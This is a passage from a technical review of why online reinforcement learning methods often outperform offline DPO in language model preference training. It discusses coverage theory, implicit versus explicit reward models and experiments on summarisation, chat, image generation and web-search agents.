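The online guarantee also requires the reward model's scores to stay within bounds. If the reward model in the original three-answer example mistakenly gives answer 3 a score of 5, the optimal policy for that reward model chooses answer 3 81% of the time, despite the KL penalty. If scores can't exceed 2, it chooses answer 3 at most 18% of the time. Some of the benefit that the theory attributes to online training therefore comes from clipping or normalising rewards, which is common in online RL. Even with bounded scores, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ can be very large, since a small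 KL divergence still allows a rare answer to become many times more likely.

A direct test of the theory is to give DPO fresh answers for the KL penalty but no new labels. Song's group call this method HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's answers. They compared it with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

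| Model | DPO: win rate | HyPO: win rate | DPO: KL divergence | HyPO: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and drifted less, so restraining the policy on its own answers seems to raise the win rate by several points. The gain at 1.4 billion parameters is about twice its standard error, and the gain at 2.8 billion is clearer. On chat, with only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained, HyPO scored 30.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. Song's group acknowledge that PPO still achieves higher win rates than HyPO on TL;DR in a similar setup. Unrestrained KL divergence therefore probably explains only part of DPO's deficit.

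### Coverage that improves during training

Song's theory treats the data as fixed, whereas Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, track how coverage changes from round to round. They analyse iterative DPO with labels from an exact source of preferences. After one round, the policy is closer to the target policy, the optimum of the shared objective. Its answers therefore represent the target better, and the next batch of labels is more informative.

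In simplified form, if the policy is at distance $r_k$ from the target and a round uses $n$ pairs, the distance after that round is roughly

$$r_{k+1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

$C(r)$ measures how badly a policy at distance $r$ can cover the target, with 1 as the best value. Kim's group show that it is at most $e^{2r}$. The next table sets $C(r)$ to this bound, with a starting distance of 3 and 1,000 pairs per round, and omits the theorem's other constants.

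| Round | Distance before | $C(r)$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

An offline method that drew all 3,000 pairs from the starting model would still have an error of about 0.37, and it would need around 360,000 pairs to reach 0.034. The starting model's poor coverage affects every pair the offline method uses, but it affects the online method mostly in the first round. This argument does not apply if the first batch is too small for that round to make progress.

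Kim and colleagues prove their result for policies that are linear in a fixed set of features, where DPO can find its exact solution in each round. They also assume that the target policy belongs to this class and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. These conditions hold only loosely for large neural networks.

A more important limit of Kim's theorem for comparing DPO with PPO is that each round brings new labels from the true source of preferences. In the classical pipeline, the reward model learns only from stored pairs. Kim's lower bound holds for any method that learns only from labelled pairs of answers from the starting model, including PPO with such a reward model. The theorem therefore shows the value of fresh labels on fresh answers. It is more relevant to online AI feedback, where a strong model keeps judging new answers, than to why PPO can beat DPO when both use the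 same labels.

In an experiment on TL;DR, Pythia 1.4B wrote new summaries in each of five rounds, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. The online policy trained on the new pairs from each round, while the offline policy trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first. Averaged over five runs, the online policy improved quickly, while the offline policy levelled off early and then got worse. But the online policy also received five times as many labelled pairs, so its advantage could come from fresher pairs, more pairs, or both.

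On chat, online DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Three epochs of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%, a gain 69% as large. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%), while online DPO scored slightly higher on GSM8K (77.3% against 76.5%).

Kim's group also describe a way to choose part of the data in advance so that two rounds of sampling suffice, whatever the starting model's coverage. Each batch mixes answers from the current policy with answers selected to make the preference labels as informative as possible. The group did not test this method, and selecting the answers requires a calculation for every prompt.

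### Reconciling coverage with the shuffling test

Tang's group reject data coverage as a full explanation of the gap, whereas Song's and Kim's theories are built on it. Part of the disagreement arises because the groups define coverage differently. Tang's group use the word for the collection of answers in a dataset, regardless of order. Song's group use it for how far a policy could raise an answer's probability above the reference model's, and Kim's group use it for how well the current policy's answers represent the target.

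Song's mechanism is compatible with the shuffling test, since it would lead us to expect a gap between online training and training on shuffled data. In an online IPO run, the loss compares the policy with the reference model on answers the policy has just written. If the policy drifted towards something like policy B, answer 3 would appear in 99% of the next pairs, and the loss could correct the drift. Shuffling keeps every answer in the dataset, but a batch no longer shows what the policy is currently writing.

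The shuffling test is harder to reconcile with Kim's theory. In Kim's linear setting, a policy fitted exactly to all the pairs from an online run should perform about as well as the last online policy, because the pairs include the informative late batches. Their order would matter only if training didn't reach the exact solution. Tang's policies probably didn't reach it, since they couldn't rank their own answers, and shuffling reduced performance less when the policies were larger or the loss was simple imitation. So the gap seems to depend on optimisation as well as on the information in the data.

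Coverage limits what a policy could learn from a dataset, while sampling affects how much of that it learns from a contrastive loss in a limited number of updates. Their relative importance probably varies with the task, as the Chatbot Arena results suggest. A developer who has completed an online run could measure this by training on the saved pairs in random order. If the resulting policy matches the online one, a broader stored dataset may be enough for similar tasks. If it falls well short, the answers need to be regenerated during training.

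## Explaining the gap: explicit and implicit rewards

Classical RLHF does better than DPO in most comparisons, even though its reward model learns from the same preference pairs. No person judges the policy's new answers, so they contain no new information about human preferences. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. In theory, then, training a reward model first should do no better than DPO.

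Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, set out to find what this argument leaves out.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

An explicit reward model gives the whole answer a single score, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the answer's tokens. Swamy's group prove that this difference doesn't matter if the two kinds of model can express exactly the same scoring functions. Both are then fitted to the same preference pairs with the same loss, so they have the same best-fitting function. The DPO policy is already optimal for that function, so reinforcement learning can at best recover the same policy.

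The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage. It assumes exact optimisation and, when there is a reference model, a network that can represent the best-fitting policy.

The group then recreated these conditions as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 human-labelled TL;DR pairs. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same pairs and had one extra linear layer. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model selected the best and the worst, and the group ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings as offline. The policy generated all its summaries before training on any of them, so this is one round of iterative DPO.

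With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the pairs. The 95% margin of error on the 600 test prompts is about six points. A round of online DPO also improved the offline DPO policy more than a second epoch on the human pairs did, although both took the same number of updates.

### The explanations they reject

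Tang and colleagues concluded that answers from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. Given that reward model, a developer could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from the policy. But this argument concerns the information in the data, not how easily a network learns from it. When Tang's group shuffled the online training data, the information stayed the same but most of the benefit of online training disappeared.

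DPO's weaker restraint on drift, which Song's group emphasise, doesn't explain the whole gap either. Swamy's online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation and still performed differently. Song's HyPO adds a KL penalty on newly generated answers, but it still performed worse than PPO.

The group nearly tripled the training data by adding summaries of posts from the fine-tuning set, but the win rate barely moved. If redundant samples help by making a good policy easier to find, adding more of them should have raised the win rate further.

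They also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human-labelled summaries came from many models, so they replaced them with summaries from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, which counts against this explanation. But online DPO starting from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, whereas it had led by 10 to 12 points with the human-labelled pairs. So some of that lead probably came from training on the policy's own summaries, not from the reward model.

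The remaining possibility is that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. They did in these experiments, but they also did better on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Implicit rewards without a reference model came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many summaries. Swamy and colleagues accept the finding but say it still needs explaining, since all three models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs.

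### The generation-verification gap

One proposed explanation is the generation-verification gap, where recognising a good answer is easier to learn than producing one. Suppose people judge summaries by a fairly simple rule. A reward model can learn that rule from relatively few pairs, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO searches all policies, so it needs more pairs to find a good one. On this account, the reward model narrows the search without adding information.

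A policy can be more complicated than the reward it maximises because it has to choose each token with the rest of the answer in mind. Take answers of two tokens, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 2 if the second token is good and 0 if it is bad. After the first token A, the reference model writes a good second token 90% of the time, and after B only 10% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each first token by the average of $e^{r}$ over its continuations, and then rescales:

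$$\text{A: } 0.9\,e^{2} + 0.1 = 6.75, \qquad \text{B: } 0.1\,e^{2} + 0.9 = 1.64.$$

The odds of A against B rise by a factor of 4.1, although neither token earns any reward itself. A reward model only has to learn what makes the second token good, but a DPO policy also has to learn how well the reference model would continue from every possible beginning. In reinforcement learning terms, DPO learns a Q-function, which values each token by what is likely to follow.

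Judging TL;DR summaries does seem to be simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the policy's own size, and a much larger one did no better. (Ivison's group, by contrast, found that a larger reward model helped considerably on maths.)

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where producing a good answer is no harder than judging one. Swamy's group made production easier by asking for two-word summaries of at most five tokens. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of online DPO then improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by at most about one point, which is within the margin of error even with 6,000 test prompts.

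Another experiment made judging harder by using ROUGE-L to rank summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference. A judge has to know the reference summary for each post, and a writer who knew it could copy it. The online round did not improve the policy's score, but another epoch of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Shorter answers are easier to cover. If the reference model gives each token of an answer a probability of one half, a policy can make a 53-token summary up to about $10^{16}$ times more likely, but a five-token one only up to 32 times. Song's coverage theory would therefore also predict a smaller gap for two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to infer the overlap from ranked pairs without seeing the references. It probably learned this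 poorly, and training on poor labels wouldn't help under any of these theories.

If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also close once there are enough pairs to determine the policy directly. The gap had not begun to shrink at 93,000 pairs. The group infer that summarisation needs far more pairs, but the prediction remains untested.

### Do implicit rewards generalise worse?

Mistakes in a DPO policy's implicit reward carry over into its responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured how often implicit and explicit reward models pick the preferred answer. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, then tested each model on held-out pairs and on five other datasets.

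On held-out pairs from the training dataset, explicit and implicit reward models both averaged about 77% accuracy across the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. Although this gap was small, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of these comparisons. It also did better in controlled tests with Gemma 2B that changed only the source of the answers or only the kind of text to summarise.

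The implicit reward was more accurate in some cases. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate than the explicit reward on UltraFeedback and Nectar, and it averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the explicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They prove that an implicit reward model can judge answers perfectly without learning to write correct ones. This counts against the explanation that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same network has to learn both tasks. A correct answer can score at least $\delta$ above any incorrect one while the probability of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Even if that factor is in the billions, a model that starts out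 writing a correct answer with probability $10^{-30}$ can learn to recognise correct answers reliably and still practically never write one.

In an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, a model learned to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without learning to produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. Pythia 1B was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the trained policy produced no correct routes.

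Razin's group instead attribute the gap to the implicit reward's reliance on particular words. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which largely reflects the answer's meaning. Training that raises one answer's score therefore also raises the scores of answers with similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens. Making one token more likely makes its alternatives less likely, and the probabilities of synonyms that fit the same context can fall the most. A DPO update can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

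In a simplified case, the group prove that this failure is complete. If every training answer is a single token and the internal representations stay fixed, DPO changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the pairs. Two tokens that appear in no pair keep equal implicit rewards however long training lasts, so accuracy in ranking them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if tokens with similar meanings have similar representations.

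To test this in real networks, they trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to rank four sentences expressing agreement with a statement above four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked all the original sentences correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit reward score paraphrased disagreement higher.

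A test with eight fixed sentences exaggerates the problem. The group also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or a maths dataset called RewardMATH, and measured how often they picked the better answer.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
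| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is evidence against any general claim that explicit rewards generalise better. It also conflicts with Lin's results, in which Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one. The results also differ on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where implicit models trailed explicit ones by at most 2.7 points in Lin's study and by more than ten in Razin's. Lin's group tuned each kind of model separately, which may account for part of the difference.

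Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why DPO produces worse policies, but reject it as the reason that implicit rewards are less accurate. That still weakens Swamy's case, because Swamy uses the lower accuracy as supporting evidence. The proof that a policy can judge responses without being able to write them shows only that such a policy exists, while Swamy's hypothesis is about how many pairs a network needs to find it. The Hamiltonian experiment is harder to reconcile with that hypothesis, because the implicit reward learned the task from the same pairs as the explicit reward and did slightly better.

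The implicit reward's reliance on particular words suggests another way an explicit reward model could help without new information. If the policy writes a good answer in words absent from the preference pairs, an explicit reward model can still give it a high score, whereas offline DPO may have made that answer less likely. Accuracy can't fully explain the gap, though, because Tang's group found that how well a policy classified stored pairs had little to do with how well it wrote.

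### When the models can't represent the truth

Swamy's equivalence proof assumes that explicit and implicit rewards are equally expressive. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the reward model, the policy or both cannot represent the ideal solution. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and compare policies on the true reward minus the KL penalty.

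| What the models can represent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| True reward and optimal policy | RLHF and DPO tie |
| True reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Optimal policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither, but both kinds of reward equally expressive | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and one kind of reward more expressive | Either can win |

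When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the reward exactly and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO finds the representable policy whose implicit reward best fits the preferences, which may be a different one. Shi et al. construct a case in which online DPO doesn't close this gap even with a carefully designed sampling scheme.

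DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too limited. This is a realistic concern, since InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Online DPO's advantage in the fourth row is less relevant to the usual comparison, because in the theory it gets labels for its new answers from the true source of preferences, while the RLHF reward model learns only from the reference model's answers.

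The group checked these predictions on a safety dataset with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but online DPO won when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too.

In the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment. Shi and colleagues also interpret this result as a case of a weak reward model, but that explanation doesn't fit well, because DPO beat even the PPO runs that used the true reward.

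With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both models are able to represent the ideal solution. Shi's group prove this for a task whose answers consist of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with the true reward

$$r(a,b) = \beta\, w^{\top}\psi(a) + \beta\,\psi_1(a,b).$$

Here $\psi$ describes a token in its context by $d$ numerical features, and $\psi_1$ is the first of them. Only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $w$ are nonzero, so the reward for the first token depends on just a few features. A reward model that uses this sparsity can estimate the reward from $n$ pairs with a squared error of about $k \log d / n$. A DPO policy has to fit the reward for $a$ plus the value of whatever is likely to follow it, as in the example with A and B. That value depends on the reference model and can involve all $d$ features. In the group's construction, no method of estimating the DPO policy can get the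 error much below $d/n$.

For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constant factors. Real rewards may be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite work in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the same calculation implies that DPO needs only 1.6 to 2.9 times as many pairs.

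A more serious limitation of the proof is that reaching an error of $k \log d / n$ requires finding the best set of $k$ features, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000. A more practical method has an error bound of about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which shrinks much more slowly with more data. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and by then the practical method's bound is above $d/n$. The theorem therefore shows that a simple reward can be easier to learn than its optimal policy, but not that a developer's reward model will benefit from this.

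The group's experiments give some practical support. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, GPT-2 Large learned preferences for better and for safer answers more accurately as an explicit reward model than through DPO. The explicit reward model's advantage grew as the number of pairs fell.

### Online DPO and checkable answers

The success of online DPO is consistent with these accounts, because online DPO also gets its labels from outside the policy. Swamy's own online runs used the DPO loss with an explicit reward model. On these accounts, the separate judge matters, not PPO's update rule. This fits Lanchantin's experiments, where online DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well.

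Lin and colleagues tested the judge's contribution more directly. They trained Gemma 2B with iterative DPO, choosing the best and worst of eight answers with either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. Both judges were trained on UltraFeedback. Offline DPO had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. After two further rounds, it was 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one. The difference of 2.7 points is slightly smaller than the 95% margin of error for two independent scores on 805 instructions, but it is in the direction both Swamy and Razin would expect.

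Using a separate reward model isn't enough to make offline training competitive. In Lanchantin's chat experiment, the same explicit reward model chose the preference pairs for the offline and online runs, but the offline run achieved less than half of online DPO's gain. The generation-verification gap can't explain a difference between runs that share a reward model, so coverage and sampling are more plausible explanations.

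The objection at the start of this section does not apply to verifiable rewards, because a program that checks a new answer supplies information that the stored data did not contain. The checker also removes the need to learn a reward, so it does not matter whether the reward is easier to learn than the policy. Swamy and colleagues mention that their theory also covers reward models trained on a checker's results, but in most current maths and code training the checker scores the answers directly.

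Online training also has an advantage when a checker labels the answers for both the online and the offline run, as in Lanchantin's maths experiment with DPO. An easily learned reward can't explain that advantage, because neither run learned a reward.

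## Where DPO matches online RL and what developers choose

Online RL outperforms DPO in most comparisons, but its lead narrows in some settings, and DPO does better in others. Some teams chose DPO because it was cheaper, so their choice is weaker evidence about quality than an experiment that measured both methods.

### Own answers, conversation and weak rewards

DPO comes closest to online RL when it trains on the model's own answers, labelled by a reliable judge. In Xu's experiments on HH-RLHF, preference pairs built this way closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On maths, Lanchantin's group matched fully online training by refreshing the pairs every 100 updates.

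Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AuraSE*, report a similar result for speech enhancement, where a model cleans up a noisy recording without changing the words. They trained the same base model separately with offline DPO, GRPO, and a form of DPO whose pairs they periodically regenerated from the latest model. The last method gave the best balance between sound quality and fidelity to the speaker. But it also drew its candidates from eight decoder settings, so regenerating the pairs may not explain all of its advantage.

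Experiments disagree on the common view that DPO suits conversation better than multi-step problems, so a developer can't assume that stored pairs are good enough just because the task is conversation. In Xu's experiments, DPO improved dialogue but failed on competitive programming. In Lanchantin's, offline DPO generally fell further behind online DPO on chat than on maths.

Online training has more opportunity to exploit a flawed reward model or AI labeller, and the evidence on this point is more consistent. On summarisation, Guo's online DPO with either of the smaller PaLM 2 labellers lost to offline DPO trained on human labels. On SafeRLHF, PPO produced a far less helpful model than DPO when PPO's reward model was trained only on safety.

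### Image generation at equal compute

Few studies match the compute of offline DPO and an online method. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did so for Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image one token at a time, much as a language model writes text. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts and reward models, with four images per prompt. DPO trained on the best and worst of four images from the starting model, while GRPO, the online method, generated its four images during training. With the HPS reward model, DPO took 2.99 hours on eight GPUs, including generation and scoring, and GRPO took 2.92.

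The in-domain test, T2I-CompBench, uses detailed prompts like those in training. The out-of-domain test, GenEval, uses short prompts that begin "a photo of".

| Reward in training | In-domain, GRPO | In-domain, DPO | Out-of-domain, GRPO | Out-of-domain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
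| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned outcome reward model | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that DPO is stronger on familiar tasks and GRPO generalises better. DPO led by 2.0 to 7.8 points in-domain, while GRPO led by 0.6 to 1.9 points out-of-domain. With two of the reward models, DPO scored below the starting model on GenEval.

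The second conclusion depends on only one of the six skills averaged in GenEval's overall score, drawing the right number of objects. GRPO scored 58% to 63% on this counting skill, and DPO scored 43% to 56%. Without counting, DPO ties with GRPO under UnifiedReward and leads under the other three rewards. DPO also moved ahead on the overall score when the group tripled the number of prompts with HPS as the reward, scoring 79.3 to GRPO's 78.2.

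DPO's largest lead came in-domain, when both methods trained on the test's own scoring tools, but GRPO may have been poorly optimised there. A well-optimised online run should do well in this setting because it trains directly on the score that the test measures. GRPO's 50.0 suggests that it was still far from the best policy it could have reached, much like the PPO runs that trained on the true reward in the original DPO paper. Using groups of only four images may have contributed. With HPS, going from four to 16 images per prompt raised GRPO's score from 50.5 to 52.0 and lowered DPO's from 53.9 to 52.9, which left DPO less than a point ahead.

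Three further rounds of DPO raised the in-domain score from 53.9 to 55.3. The GenEval score rose from 77.3 to 78.2 after two rounds and then fell to 77.5, which the group attributes to overfitting. These results are good evidence for DPO when the training budget is short and the set of prompts is known, but they don't show which method would do better after longer training.

### Agents that search the web

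A deep research agent answers a hard question by searching the web, reading pages and searching again. Training one with online RL is expensive because every new attempt calls outside services. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost by running GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes.

OffSeeker's developers trained the agent without online RL. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded research sessions from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each new task several times, and a strong language model scored the attempts. The developers paired the best two attempts with the worst two, which gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. They used these pairs for one stage of DPO. The pairs fit the description of DPO's best case because they came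 from the model's own answers and were scored by a strong judge.

The table gives the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly on five of the six benchmarks. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 |
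| WebExplorer 8B, with RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 |
| DeepDive 9B, SFT | – | 15.7 | 5.6 | – | 35.0 |
| DeepDive 9B, with RL | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | – | 38.0 |
| WebSailor 32B | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | – | 53.3 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, with RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – |

On the sixth benchmark, WebWalkerQA, OffSeeker scored 61.7% and WebExplorer 58.0%, so each agent led on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also roughly matched the first WebSailor, which is four times as large and used online RL, but scored far below WebSailor-v2.

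These comparisons are poorly matched, because the agents learned from different data and most started from different models. Zhou and colleagues tested WebExplorer themselves but took most of the other scores from earlier reports. OffSeeker's SFT version already beat DeepDive's RL version by 9.1 points on BrowseComp-ZH, before any DPO, so its lead there comes mainly from better example sessions. The group's own GRPO run would have been a better comparison, since it started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and used some of the same tasks, but they ran it to measure cost and stopped after 50 updates.

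Each agent's gain over its own SFT version is more informative. DPO raised OffSeeker's scores by 1.0 to 3.9 points across the six benchmarks. RL raised WebSailor-v2's scores by 6.7 to 15.8 points, but changed DeepDive's by only −0.6 to +3.0 points. Online RL can therefore produce much larger gains than this DPO stage did, though it doesn't always.

Even DPO's 3.9-point gain on GAIA is uncertain. The percentages appear to come from a test of 103 questions, so the gain amounts to four questions, and the 95% margin of error is about 14 points. But DPO also improved the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions on both benchmarks that the group reports for them, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

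The group lists its own search fees as zero, but that covers only the training, and collecting the stored sessions required live web access. The pairs needed at least 21,000 attempts on top of the 33,000 example sessions. At an average of about 11 tool calls each, that is about 600,000 calls. If every call were a paid search, they would cost $600 at the group's price of $1 per thousand. The saving comes from paying these fees only once, since anyone can reuse the data for another training run.

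### Choices made largely for cost

Meta reported in 2024 that it explored PPO for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. Meta published no scores for PPO, so outsiders can't judge how well the company tuned it. Meta trained in six rounds and collected new human preferences along the way, using answers from its latest models, so its method was iterative DPO rather than fully offline DPO.

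The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave more specific compute figures for Tülu 3, its open set of models and training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine-hours. Without much tuning, PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. The Ai2 team acknowledged that more compute or tuning might have improved PPO. It also tried SimPO but chose a version of DPO that normalises for answer length.

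Ai2 needed a method for a long series of experiments. With PPO, each change to the preference data would have meant training another reward model and running PPO again, so the team did most of its preference tuning with DPO. It used PPO mainly for a later stage with verifiable rewards, which needed no reward model. The near tie in scores is a good reason not to use 14 times as much compute, but it is weak evidence that DPO is as good as PPO, since Ivison's group found PPO 1.2 points ahead on UltraFeedback after tuning both.

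### DPO as a starting point for RL

Ai2 ran a more direct test with its next generation of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline of SFT, DPO and then an improved version of GRPO, which uses a mixture of verifiable rewards and scores from a language-model judge. To find out whether DPO was worth keeping, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without it, running RL for 1,000 updates each time.

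| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone beat RL alone on seven of the ten tests, including both maths competitions and both coding tests, but RL was clearly better at following exact instructions. The two stages also helped in largely separate ways. DPO alone added 2.6 points to the SFT average and RL alone added 1.8, while both together added 4.0, close to the sum.

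Each score comes from a single run. Based on the variation the team measured on each benchmark, the 95% margin for a difference between two of these averages is about 0.6 points. DPO's 0.8-point lead over RL barely exceeds that margin, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The full pipeline's 2.2-point lead over RL alone is more convincing.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two stages learned from different sources. For DPO, the team took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, an approach called delta learning. The larger Qwen model averaged 83.2 on the ten tests, so DPO had a much stronger teacher, while RL had only its checkers and judge. The length of the RL runs also matters. Extending RL on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 updates raised its AIME 2025 score from 72.5%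 to 78.1%, and scores were still rising when the team ran out of compute.

The model didn't improve by imitating the stronger teacher. When the team fine-tuned an SFT model on the chosen answers alone, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and it got worse on every test. DPO on the full pairs raised the average to 72.9. The team suspects that the chosen answers were no better than the examples the model had already learned from, but that their contrast with very poor answers was still useful for training. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by contrast, fine-tuning Tülu 3 8B on the best answers achieved nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. Imitation probably helps a model more when it has seen fewer good examples.

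Olmo 3 also shows that DPO can work well with answers from other models if the pairs are chosen carefully. The team first tried to modernise its older data pipeline by having newer, better models write the answers. This brought no improvement, probably because both answers in a pair were now good. On a separate 7-billion-parameter chat model, including answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta learning raised it to 60.4.

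The approach may be hard for others to copy. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B and describes the results as underperforming, with average changes between −3.0% and +1.6%. When all the chosen answers come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, a policy can lower its loss by learning to distinguish the two models. More varied sources make that shortcut harder. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers was also smaller than in Olmo 3, whose chosen answers came from a model eight times the size of Qwen3 4B.

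### Why many pipelines use both

RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the policy sometimes produces one. DPO can make correct answers more common even if the policy hasn't produced any yet, because it learns from contrasts between other models' answers. After DPO, the Olmo 3 reasoning model was more likely than the SFT model to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, even though its outputs were less varied. RL could then make some of those occasional successes reliable.

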